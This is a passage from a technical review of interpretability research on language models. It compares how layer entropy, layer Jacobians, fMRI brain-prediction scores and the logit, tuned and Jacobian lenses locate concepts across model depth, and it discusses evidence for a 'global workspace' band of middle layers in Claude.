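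The researchers confirmed the cause by removing the first MLP block's update to the opening marker in Llama-3-8B. The marker's vector then stayed at an ordinary size, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The removal also stopped attention heads from concentrating on the marker, a pattern known as an attention sink. A head that concentrates on the marker has almost no effect, because the marker contributes almost nothing to the head's output. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the vector's growth to one layer, after which its direction stays stable, though Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the growth happens in several steps in some models.

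The same layer can look both expanded and compressed because the two measurements use different sets of tokens. Layer 10 of Llama-3-8B, for example, lies within both the peak that Cheng and colleagues found and the valley. Their cloud contains only the last tokens of thousands of texts, so it excludes the opening marker. The entropy describes all the tokens of one text, including the marker, which dominates the result. Texts can therefore differ from one another along many directions at a layer where the marker's very large vector accounts for nearly all the size within each text.

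Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the valley to propose a theory of three phases. Tokens mix broadly up to about 20 percent depth, mixing slows and representations compress up to about 85 percent, and the last layers refine individual tokens. They link the compression to the good performance of intermediate layers on embedding tasks. The evidence for slower mixing is fairly strong, because they observed the attention patterns directly. The evidence linking compression to useful content is weaker, because low entropy mostly reflects the marker and doesn't show that the content words have lost detail. In Llama-3-8B, the huge vector is present in almost every layer, so it can't by itself explain why classification works best in the middle. A more direct test would remove the huge vector and check whether classification gets worse.

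### How a layer transforms a small change

The measures so far describe the hidden states at each layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, describe what a layer does to them. They change a hidden state very slightly and record how the state after the next layer changes. A matrix called the Jacobian contains the result for every possible small change:

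J = I + (the matrix of derivatives of the layer's update F)

The identity matrix I appears because each layer adds its update to the existing state. This Jacobian covers one layer, whereas the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of all the remaining layers.

A symmetric matrix stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes, so a small change along one of those axes stays on that line. A rotation changes its direction. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions that each layer amplifies most with the 64 corresponding output directions. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space, and random directions would give about 0.016. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The early layers therefore mostly redirect changes, while the late layers mostly preserve their direction. OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B showed the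 same general pattern.

The late layers' matrices are more symmetric than those of earlier layers, but they still contain some rotation, which a fully symmetric matrix would not. Much of the trend comes from the identity matrix. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed it to examine the updates alone, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. The late layers look more symmetric because their updates are smaller relative to what passes through unchanged, so the finding doesn't show that they perform a simpler kind of computation.

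Training shapes the pattern. In an untrained OLMo, the middle and late layers were almost perfectly symmetric, at 0.95 and 0.98. Training lowered symmetry to 0.65 in the middle layers but only to 0.86 in the late ones. If early layers keep redirecting their inputs, a concept's direction should change more from layer to layer there than near the output, which would be one reason to train a separate probe for each layer.

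Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers shows how a small change to the embedding affects the final hidden state. In Llama, most of the effect ran through about seven of 4,096 directions. The model could still carry more than seven concepts, because the count gives little weight to weaker directions. The count also describes small changes around existing states, so different texts could use different directions.

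A larger limitation for the question of concepts is that Fernando and Guitchounts passed each hidden state through each layer by itself, without the other tokens in the text. Their Jacobians therefore show how a layer transforms what is already at one position, but not how it moves information between words, which is how a model would connect "boot" with "country".

### Predicting brain activity from a layer

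Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Cheng and Antonello used recordings from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of English podcast stories, which gave about 33,000 measurements per voxel. They gave the same words to a language model, saved the hidden states at one layer, and averaged these down to the slower rate of the scanner. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so they predicted each measurement from the hidden states of the four preceding scans:

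predicted signal at scan t = w₁ · h(t−1) + w₂ · h(t−2) + w₃ · h(t−3) + w₄ · h(t−4)

This has the same form as a linear probe, except that it predicts a blood signal instead of a label. For Pythia-6.9B, each of the four weight vectors has 4,096 numbers, so every voxel needs 16,384 weights. With so many, ordinary regression would fit a lot of noise. Ridge regression limits this by penalizing large weights, and it chooses the weights that minimize

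(sum of squared errors) + α × (sum of squared weights)

where a larger α forces the weights to be smaller. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and measured signals on data that the regression hasn't seen. Repeating the procedure for each layer gives a depth profile, in which a high score means that a linear map can recover much of the voxel's activity from that layer.

### Two phases

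Cheng and Antonello compared this brain score with intrinsic dimension in three sizes of OPT and in Pythia-6.9B. The two measures rose and fell together across the layers, with average correlations between 0.85 and 0.96. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the brain score peaked at layer 17, or 71 percent depth. In Pythia it peaked at layer 13 of 32, or 41 percent. Cheng and Antonello also trained a lens to predict the next token from each layer of OPT-1.3B, and its error began to fall steeply at layer 17.

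They take this as evidence that the model's layers divide into an abstraction phase, which produces the match with the brain, and a prediction phase, which reduces it. The alternative explanation is that the match exists because brains also predict upcoming words. Their results count against a simple version of this explanation, since the layers that best predicted the next token were not the ones that best matched the brain.

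The correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. 24 layers therefore give far fewer than 24 independent observations, and any two curves that peak in the same part of the stack will correlate strongly. Another measure of dimension, which counts linear directions and gives more weight to the largest, also correlated with the brain score in OPT but not in Pythia. The best evidence comes from nine versions of Pythia saved during training. The peak in intrinsic dimension moved between layers before settling where the brain score peaked, so the architecture alone can't have fixed its position. The change from abstraction to prediction was also more gradual in Pythia than in OPT, so it is doubtful that models generally have a sharp boundary between the two phases.

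### Brain regions that respond to concepts

The podcast recordings can't separate a concept from the words that express it. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, each as a sentence, a picture and a cloud of related words. A voxel counted as consistent if the same concepts tended to produce strong responses in all three forms. For example, a voxel that responded strongly to every version of "bird" and weakly to every version of "art" would count.

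The researchers then tested 15 models, some trained on text alone and others on text and images. Across 360 brain areas, the models predicted responses to sentences better where consistency was higher (correlation 0.79). One of the most consistent regions lies on the underside of the brain, near areas involved in vision. There, the models predicted more consistent voxels better, but a voxel's preference for language made almost no difference. This suggests that the hidden states share something with the brain beyond language processing.

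The shared content may not be purely conceptual. The pictures appeared together with the concept's name, so people read the same word in all three forms, and some of the consistency may come from recognizing that word. The study also doesn't show where concepts appear across a model's layers, because Ryskina and colleagues reported only the best-performing layer for each model and brain region.

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and concluded that they support an advantage for intermediate layers. The review is qualitative and doesn't combine the findings into a single estimate. It also includes the study by Cheng and Antonello, so it isn't fully independent of their evidence. The review makes the general tendency more credible but doesn't identify a particular depth.

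### What a match can't show

A good brain score doesn't show that a layer reasons. People in the podcast study only had to listen, so a match with their brain activity links a layer to following a story at least as much as to drawing conclusions. The regression can also use any information that the hidden states and the brain signal share. A layer that represents a kitchen setting and an angry speaker can help predict voxels that respond to places or emotions, even if it infers nothing from either fact. Cheng and Antonello warn that similarity alone provides little evidence about the brain's mechanisms, and the same applies to the model's.

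The layer that best predicts brain recordings may simply have the richest description of the text. A regression can use everything a layer contains, so a layer that represents topic, grammar, speaker and setting will probably predict many different targets well. The close match between brain scores and intrinsic dimension fits this explanation. The same explanation would account for why classifiers often do well on similar layers, even if those layers have no special resemblance to the brain.

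López-Cardona and colleagues describe a related problem in comparisons between models. Larger models usually predict brain activity better, but their hidden states also have more dimensions, which gives the regression more predictors. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the apparent benefit of size shrank or reversed. All layers of a single model have the same number of dimensions, so that number can't explain differences between them, but the number of directions each layer actually uses might. Other studies in the review found that particular linguistic properties contribute to the match, and that some of the match remains after controlling for word-level information and next-word prediction, so richness may not be the whole explanation. To test whether reasoning adds anything, researchers could scan people as they read nearly identical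 passages, only some of which require an inference, and check whether the middle layers predict the difference in brain activity.

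## Translating a middle layer into words

A lens can identify a layer's content because it outputs a list of tokens, whereas intrinsic dimension and brain scores can only suggest that the content is rich. The three main lenses all end by applying the unembedding, but they treat the hidden state differently first. This difference is enough to make the same concept appear at different depths depending on the lens, as "spider" did in Gemma.

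### Three formulas

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's last step to the hidden state after any layer l:

logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

Here W_U is the unembedding, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that layer l represents concepts the same way the last layer does. *LLM Microscope* (2025) points out that ordinary training doesn't usually prepare intermediate hidden states for the unembedding, so the two often don't match.

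Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct this mismatch. It has a trained matrix A and a trained vector b for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W_U · (A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, explains that training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens therefore learns to predict the model's final output from layer l.

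The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues also uses a matrix for each layer, but they measure this matrix instead of training it:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Jacobian lens = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

The derivative describes how the final hidden state at position t′ responds to a very small change in the hidden state at layer l and position t. The average covers many prompts, all positions t, and every position t′ from t onward, because attention can carry the effect of that change to later tokens. If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens.

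Gurnee and colleagues computed the average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each batch requires one backward pass (the computation that produces derivatives) for every dimension of the hidden state, so measuring J(l) takes thousands of passes. After that, each reading takes only one extra matrix multiplication. In their tests, 10 sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses, and more data helped modestly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.

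The formula also gives a direction for every token. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, show that a token's rank depends only on the inner product of the hidden state with

d(token) = J(l)ᵀ · u(token)

where u is the token's row in the unembedding, adjusted for the fixed part of the final rescaling, and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the matrix. The lens is therefore like a set of linear probes, one per token, that need no labelled examples. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), d is also the direction in which a small change raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts. This is why researchers can use the same vector to read a concept and to steer with it.

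### Italy in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions and layer 20 stores "Italy" as (1, 0). The later layers add a total of (−1, 1) to this state, which turns it into (0, 1). The unembedding's row for "Italy" is (0, 1), so the model can say the word at the end. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens at layer 20 gives

(0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0

If the later layers rotate every state in this way, J has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The Jacobian lens first computes J · (1, 0) = (0, 1), and then

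(0, 1) · (0, 1) = 1

The logit lens can also give a wrong word here, even when the layer represents Italy clearly. If an unrelated token such as "general" has the row (1, 0), it scores 1 under the logit lens and 0 under the Jacobian lens.

In this example, every context has the same J. In a real model the Jacobian varies with the text, and averaging can hide a strong effect. Suppose a direction means "the statement is true". If the prompt asks whether the statement is true, strengthening this direction raises the score of "yes" by 1. If the prompt asks whether the statement is false, it lowers the score by 1. With equal numbers of both prompts, the average effect is

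(1 + (−1)) / 2 = 0

The Jacobian lens then gives "yes" a score of zero, although the direction affects the answer every time. An empty reading can therefore mean either that the layer lacks the concept or that the concept's effect depends on the context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-dimensional case in a proof.

### Why a derivative instead of a regression

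The tuned and Jacobian lenses can both correct for a rotation, so it is not obvious why their readings differ. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, offers an explanation in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. He treats the tuned lens as a form of linear regression, which finds the best guess for the final layer given the current hidden state. If that state represents basketball, the guess includes anything that later layers tend to compute in texts about basketball. A Jacobian measures which outputs would become more likely if the state represented basketball very slightly more strongly. Nanda argues that such a small change is not enough to trigger the later computation, so the result stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

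The two approaches also treat coincidences differently. Suppose "Italy" is active throughout a cookbook, and the next word is often "pasta" because of other words in the recipe. The tuned lens uses only the hidden state at one position, so it can learn to predict "pasta" from "Italy". But if strengthening "Italy" doesn't make "pasta" more likely in a given passage, the Jacobian for that passage won't link "Italy" to "pasta".

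Nanda's argument is plausible, but the separation isn't perfect. In a prompt that asks for Italy's currency, slightly more "Italy" probably leads to slightly more "euro". This effect is absent from the Jacobian lens only to the extent that few of the texts used to compute the average ask for a currency. Stein's lemma also limits how general the argument can be. It implies that the average Jacobian would equal the regression matrix if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution and the final state depended only on the hidden state at the same position. Yan and colleagues used the lemma in 2026 to analyse the Jacobian lens as an approximate regression. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, since a few of their values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The final state also depends on other positions. The lenses can differ because real models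 depart from the lemma's assumptions in these ways, so the size of the difference may vary between models.

Nanda also thinks that most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from taking future tokens into account. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", along with facts such as "Chicago". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there, so a method based on the next token is unlikely to find it, but it may well appear a few words later. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the Jacobian lens to the current position, it did only slightly better than the logit lens at recovering unspoken concepts.

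If Nanda is right, the rotation in the two-dimensional example explains less of the advantage than one might expect. But the test counted a concept as found no matter which layer the lens found it in, so a lens that found "Mars" ten layers earlier than its rival would score no higher if both found it. Nanda notes that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, the restricted version did give better readings in earlier layers. Correcting for rotation may therefore matter more for locating a concept than these scores suggest.

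### What each lens does to the depth profile

The logit lens tends to place concepts too late. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the middle layers as a rotated frame, where the unembedding's decoding accuracy was about 0.05 to 0.08 and a learned linear lens reached 0.30 to 0.36. A mechanism that links "best" to "worst" appeared only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but six layers earlier with the tuned lens.

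*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses at each layer of a 12-layer model, numbered 0 to 11. It measures how often the top-ranked token is correct over 204,800 tokens. At layer 5, the logit lens is right 8.6 percent of the time and the tuned lens 16.2 percent. At layer 11, both are right 39 percent of the time. The gap in depth between the lenses depends on the accuracy threshold. The tuned lens first exceeds 10 percent at layer 2 and the logit lens at layer 6, a difference of a third of the model. They first exceed 20 percent at layers 7 and 8, respectively. A claim that predictions "emerge" at a certain layer therefore needs to specify both the lens and the accuracy threshold.

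Readings from the earliest layers are unreliable for a different reason. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the logit lens mostly ranks rare tokens first in these layers. Nearly random rankings would give the same result, because rare tokens make up most of the vocabulary. The tuned lens tends to rank very common tokens first, which could mean either that the model starts with safe guesses or that the lens has learned to make them itself.

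Evidence conflicts on whether the tuned lens's early guesses reflect the hidden states or a bias introduced by training. In the first third of Claude's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix A did almost nothing. The lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the fixed vector b, which is the same for every text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested for such a bias and concluded that the early guesses reflect real information in the hidden states. The accuracy figures in *Darkness Visible* support this conclusion for a small model. A lens that ignored its input would be equally accurate at every layer, but the tuned lens improves from 3.5 percent on the embeddings to 11.7 percent at layer 3. The answer may differ between models, and the first third of Claude probably contains many more layers than the first third of a 12-layer model.

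In the middle layers, the tuned lens can also obscure an intermediate concept by ranking the final answer above it. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a prompt for which Claude had to think of Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but below 58 percent depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent depth onward, with "Mars" lower in its list at some layers. A depth profile for "red" would therefore start much earlier with the tuned lens than with the Jacobian lens, and a tuned-lens profile for "Mars" might show almost nothing.

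The tuned lens behaves this way because it is trained to match the model's final output. If a middle layer contains early signs that the answer will be "red", ranking "red" first matches that output better than ranking the intermediate step first. The tuned lens is therefore useful for finding when an answer becomes predictable, but less useful for finding when the model represents the concepts that lead to it.

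Gurnee and colleagues' comparison on Claude gives roughly this pattern:

| Relative depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise | Guesses that owe their advantage to the fixed vector | Mostly noise |
| 38–58% | Few unspoken concepts | Eventual output | Begins to find unspoken concepts |
| 62–92% | Increasingly agrees with the Jacobian lens | Eventual output | Finds unspoken concepts |
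| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

They also tested the lenses on six groups of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and associations, but substantial for the other four groups, which included multilingual prompts and arithmetic. The tuned lens came last overall. It recovered almost nothing at full stops and line breaks, where the next token reveals little about the model's reasoning.

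Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept to test whether the answer depends on it. On the multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. The Jacobian lens has an advantage in this test because it is built from average effects on the output, but that advantage matters for finding concepts the model uses.

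### Concepts without a single token

All three lenses are limited to single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so they have no entry for a concept like "black hole". Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first represent the concept of a black hole. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could just as well begin "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would give the same sum.

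Concept Lens has the model complete promising fragments into phrases, then derives a direction for each phrase from the hidden states the model produces while keeping that phrase in mind. With initial fragments from the Jacobian lens, it put the correct phrase in the top ten for an average of 36.6 percent of 2,400 prompts across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Adding the correct phrase to the list of candidates raised this to at least 80 percent for every model, so most of the failures came from not proposing the right phrase. The hidden states probably contain whole phrases much more often than a list of single tokens suggests.

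Gurnee and colleagues built another extension, the template lens, from the average hidden state just before each of about 12,700 words. It found concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer ones. But the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, like the tuned lens, as expected since both are fitted to what the model is about to output.

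The single-token limit could change the shape of a depth profile as well as lower it. The final layers prepare the prediction of a single token, so what they represent has a name in the Jacobian lens's vocabulary. Middle layers may represent a phrase or a whole situation, and early layers may track grammar or the position of a word piece, which often have no single-token name. If the share of concepts with single-token names increases with depth, the lens will make earlier layers look emptier than they are. Researchers would need to compare one-token and longer concepts layer by layer to measure this effect.

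### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent test in 2026 found no advantage for the Jacobian lens on GPT-2. The tester compared it with the logit lens on 60 new prompts and recorded how highly each ranked the token that the model would choose next. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Its reported lead at the remaining layer was one place, at around rank 220, which the tester dismissed as a rounding error.

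The tester also scored the lenses at layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the next five tokens of each text. The Jacobian lens should do relatively well on this test, because its average includes effects on later tokens, but it gave those tokens probabilities several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. It was also worse than the logit lens in GPT-2 medium, where the gap was larger for the later tokens than for the first. A coding error is unlikely to explain this, because the tester's program matched the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J, and its derivatives agreed with those estimated by making small changes to the real network.

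The first fit used 30 sequences and the second used 150, compared with 1,000 in the original study. The small sample probably isn't the main reason for the failure, since the second fit gave nearly the same result and 10 sequences were enough for Claude. The choice of positions mattered more. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although it still lost every comparison. The unusually large vectors at the start of a text may distort the average in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in Claude from leaving out the first tokens.

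The scoring is a more serious limitation. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token, so the main GPT-2 result agrees with theirs. But a next-token test penalizes a lens for ranking "Mars" first when the model is about to output "red", even though "Mars" is the correct intermediate concept. The GPT-2 test included no prompts with known intermediate concepts. Scoring by next-token rank can also reward a lens for listing common tokens. When the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in J, the Jacobian lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers, but it ranked only nine different tokens first, all generic filler such as commas.

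GPT-2 is also a favourable case for the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues had already found works reasonably well on it. If GPT-2's middle layers represent tokens much as its last layer does, there is little rotation to correct. The poor result on future tokens is harder to dismiss, though a test based on exact probabilities may underrate a lens that was never fitted to produce them. The replication therefore doesn't refute the findings on Claude, and Nanda reports reproducing the core claims on a much larger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The GPT-2 results are still a reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens works better in every model.

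### Which directions survive the average

The average Jacobian can look quite unlike the Jacobians that go into it. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 of them for each of four open models, from the middle layer to the last, and found that the average had a noticeably different structure from the individual matrices. To explain what remains, they split the strength of any direction v in the Jacobian lens into three factors:

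strength(v) = a(v) × ρ_lag(v) × ρ_context(v)

The magnitude, a, is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final hidden states. It is large if the change grows across layers and persists across tokens. The lag coherence, ρ_lag, measures how much of the effect remains after averaging over later tokens within a text. It is 1 if the effect always points the same way and near 0 if it keeps reversing. The context coherence, ρ_context, measures how much of that averaged effect remains after also averaging over different texts.

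For the "statement is true" direction, a and ρ_lag might both be 1, but ρ_context is 0, so the strength is 0. A direction with a large effect can also have a lower strength than a steadier direction with a smaller effect. With a = 2, ρ_lag = 0.5 and ρ_context = 0.8, the strength is 0.8, while a direction with all three factors equal to 1 has a strength of 1.

The formula follows directly from the definitions, so the experiments mainly test whether the factors can predict what the lens finds in a trained network. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables. They controlled how long each variable lasted, how fast it changed from token to token, and how much its effect depended on the context. The lens ranked the variables largely in the predicted order. When they varied the speed of change, for example, the order was correct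 in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The context experiment was noisier, and the transformers treated the most context-dependent variable more consistently than the theory predicted.

These preferences help explain some of the findings on Claude. When Claude copies a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" stays relevant across many tokens, so it has high lag coherence. A word's part of speech changes with almost every token, so the lens tends to miss it even if the model uses it constantly. Ostrow and colleagues propose a variant that gives later tokens alternating weights to pick out such fast-changing information. The variant worked in the toy models, but they haven't tested it on a language model.

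The theory also shows why a lens direction can have a large effect while accounting for little of the hidden state's variance. Suppose a coherent direction has variance 0.1 and an incoherent one has variance 1. The lens selects only the coherent direction, which accounts for 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent, of the total. A direction's variance doesn't measure the strength of its effect, so the J-space could play a large role in the model's answers even though Gurnee and colleagues found that it never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance.

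### Whether the lens could create a middle band

The band of workspace layers that Gurnee and colleagues found, from about 38 to 92 percent depth, could partly be an artifact of the lens. A small change in an early layer still has to pass through most of the network, and each later layer can redirect it differently depending on the text. Averaging across texts will then cancel much of its effect, so the lens might miss concepts that are present in the early layers. This fits the finding that the lens's token directions occupy only a small part of the available space in those layers.

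The definition of the lens also makes it shift towards the next token near the output, whatever else the hidden state contains. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry information to other positions, so a change to the hidden state can affect only the current prediction. With a few layers left, a change probably still has limited influence on later tokens. This shift and the effect described above could together produce noise in the early layers, lasting concepts in the middle and next-token predictions at the end.

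But the theory doesn't predict where the boundaries should be. Suppose each layer of a 40-layer model preserves 90 percent of a direction's context coherence. The coherence would be 0.9²⁶, or about 0.065, at layer 14 and 0.9²⁴, or about 0.080, at layer 16. It would reach 0.66 only at layer 36. Coherence would therefore rise gradually through the layers, rather than start suddenly about a third of the way up. A sharp boundary would require something to change in the model's own layers. A change made early also has more layers in which to grow, and its growth in magnitude could offset the loss of coherence.

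Ostrow and colleagues can't settle the question, because they tested their theory only on toy models and measured the Jacobians of real language models only from the middle layer. Measuring all three factors at every layer of a large model would show how much of the band the lens's biases explain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers may hold concepts in a form their lens can't detect. The theory makes that possibility more credible, so the lens's failure to find abstract concepts in the first third of the layers is weak evidence that the model has none there. Better evidence would require a measurement that doesn't use the lens.

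## The band of layers that holds unspoken concepts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use five measures to place the workspace band in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between about 38 and 92 percent depth. Of the 25 layers they sampled, nine fall in the sensory part below the band, 14 in the band and two in the motor part above it. All five measures rely on the Jacobian lens, so the case for the band depends heavily on whether experiments without the lens find changes at the same depths.

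### Five measures of the boundaries

Two of the measures need no text, because they describe the lens's token directions, which differ from layer to layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the directions at two layers. Because the layers in between may rotate the space, it doesn't match individual directions but compares how the tokens relate to each other. For each layer, it takes a table K of the similarities between every pair of token directions, shifts the table so that its rows and columns average zero, and computes

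CKA = [sum of K₁ × K₂ over all entries] / √([sum of K₁²] × [sum of K₂²])

If "Italy" is close to "Spain" and far from "seven" at both layers, and other tokens also keep their relative distances, the result is near 1 even if every direction has rotated.

Effective dimension is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given proportion of the variance among the token directions. If the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and 50 of them capture nearly all the variance, the effective dimension is 5 percent. A low share means the directions for thousands of tokens lie mostly in a small part of the space.

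The other three measures use the lens's readings on real text. Next-token accuracy is how often the model's own next-token prediction appears among the top tokens in the lens. Kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. For the scores s that the lens gives to all tokens at one position,

excess kurtosis = [average of (s − mean)⁴] / variance² − 3

The excess kurtosis of a bell curve is zero. If 10,000 tokens have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, except for ten tokens that each score 10, the excess kurtosis is about 7.7. Persistence measures how much more often the top token at one position is also the top token a few positions later than it would be if the positions were shuffled. It is the natural log of the ratio of the two match rates. If the top tokens match 2 percent of the time in the original order and 0.2 percent after shuffling, persistence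 is about 2.3.

Gurnee and colleagues found the following pattern:

| Measure | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers (CKA) | One block of similar layers | A long second block | A small third block |
| Effective dimension | Small | Rises sharply at the start | Rises again, less steeply |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Slow rise | Steep jump |
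| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Rises from the start | Falls |
| Persistence | Near the shuffled level | Sharp rise, then a peak | Falls back towards the shuffled level |

The agreement on the lower boundary is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be, because every measure uses the same average Jacobian. When the token directions crowd into a few dimensions, the lens can't separate many concepts, so its readings would be poor whatever the hidden states contained. Persistence is the most informative measure of content. A guess at the next token changes with almost every word, so a reading that lasts for several words is probably something else, such as a topic. But the theory of Ostrow and colleagues implies that the lens favours lasting content, which could account for some of the persistence.

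The boundaries are also probably less sharp than they look. If only every fourth layer is sampled, a change that takes four layers looks like a single jump. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sampling exaggerates the sharpness of the CKA blocks.

### A word halfway between two countries

To test the lower boundary without the lens, the researchers gave Claude a word that was partly one country and partly another. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two embeddings:

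mixed embedding = (1 − α) × e(B) + α × e(A)

If B is France and A is China, α = 0 gives plain "France", α = 1 gives plain "China", and α = 0.5 gives an equal mixture that no real text could produce. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, or 640 combinations, and raised α from 0 to 1 in each. At every layer, they measured how far the hidden state had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

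share = [(h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0))] / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for plain "France" and 1 for plain "China". It uses only hidden states from the same sentence, position and layer, with no Jacobian, unembedding or trained probe, so a fault in the lens can't affect it.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so the hidden state roughly copied the mixture it received. From about 38 percent depth, the share stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched between them at a threshold value of α. This is the best evidence that the lower boundary reflects a change in the model, because this switching starts at the same depth where the lens-based measures change.

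The change still takes several layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α had to increase for the share to go from 10 to 90 percent. A hidden state that copied the mixture exactly would need an increase of 0.8. They split each hidden state into a part along the two countries' lens directions and a part outside the J-space, and in both parts the required increase fell steeply between about 21 and 42 percent depth. The 38 percent mark is therefore close to the end of a transition that starts much earlier.

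An average share of 0.5 could mean that every hidden state is undecided, or that half have settled on each country. Single trials distinguish these cases. In trials with the most ambiguous mixtures, most shares were near 0.5 in the early layers. By about halfway through the model, the part of the hidden state in the J-space had mostly settled on one country or the other, while many shares for the rest were still near 0.5. By the middle of the band, both parts had settled.

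In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the cognitive neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss whether this counts as "ignition". They helped develop the theory behind the term, in which the brain selects some information and makes it available to many processes at once. Ignition is the sudden, self-amplifying entry of that information into the shared workspace. In their first draft, they wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in Claude and proposed tests with stimuli of graded strength. In a note added later, they describe the results on ambiguous inputs as a quick transition to an all-or-none representation.

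Gradual amplification across layers can produce a threshold in the result without a sudden event at any one layer. If each layer multiplies the hidden state's lean towards one country by 1.5, a lean of 0.01 from the midpoint becomes 0.015 after one layer and exceeds 0.5, the full distance to an endpoint, after ten. Tiny differences in α would then decide the outcome. The experiment also forces a choice between two countries. Dehaene and Naccache proposed varying the strength of a single stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, which would test whether a weak concept stays out of the workspace altogether.

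The task is closer to recognizing a word than to reasoning about it. The sharpening between 21 and 42 percent depth could be where the model finishes identifying the input. That would support describing the early layers as input processing, but it provides little evidence about what the later layers do.

### Concepts below the boundary

In the same experiment, the lens ranked neither country highly in the very first layers. A few layers later, it listed the country if the input was unambiguous, and by 38 percent depth it listed one of the two countries even for the most ambiguous mixtures. The lens can therefore read some concepts in the first third of the layers, although Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space there as carrying essentially no meaningful content on ordinary text. The difference is probably that these countries were the input words themselves. Finding "France" at the word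 "France" is easier than finding "Italy" in a description of a boot, which requires inference.

The lens may also miss inferred concepts in these layers, since it can miss properties that the model clearly represents even inside the band, where it works best. In an experiment there, researchers trained probes for properties such as verb tense and removed the part of each probe that lay in the J-space. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When the researchers asked Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose in the ranking but the probe barely moved.

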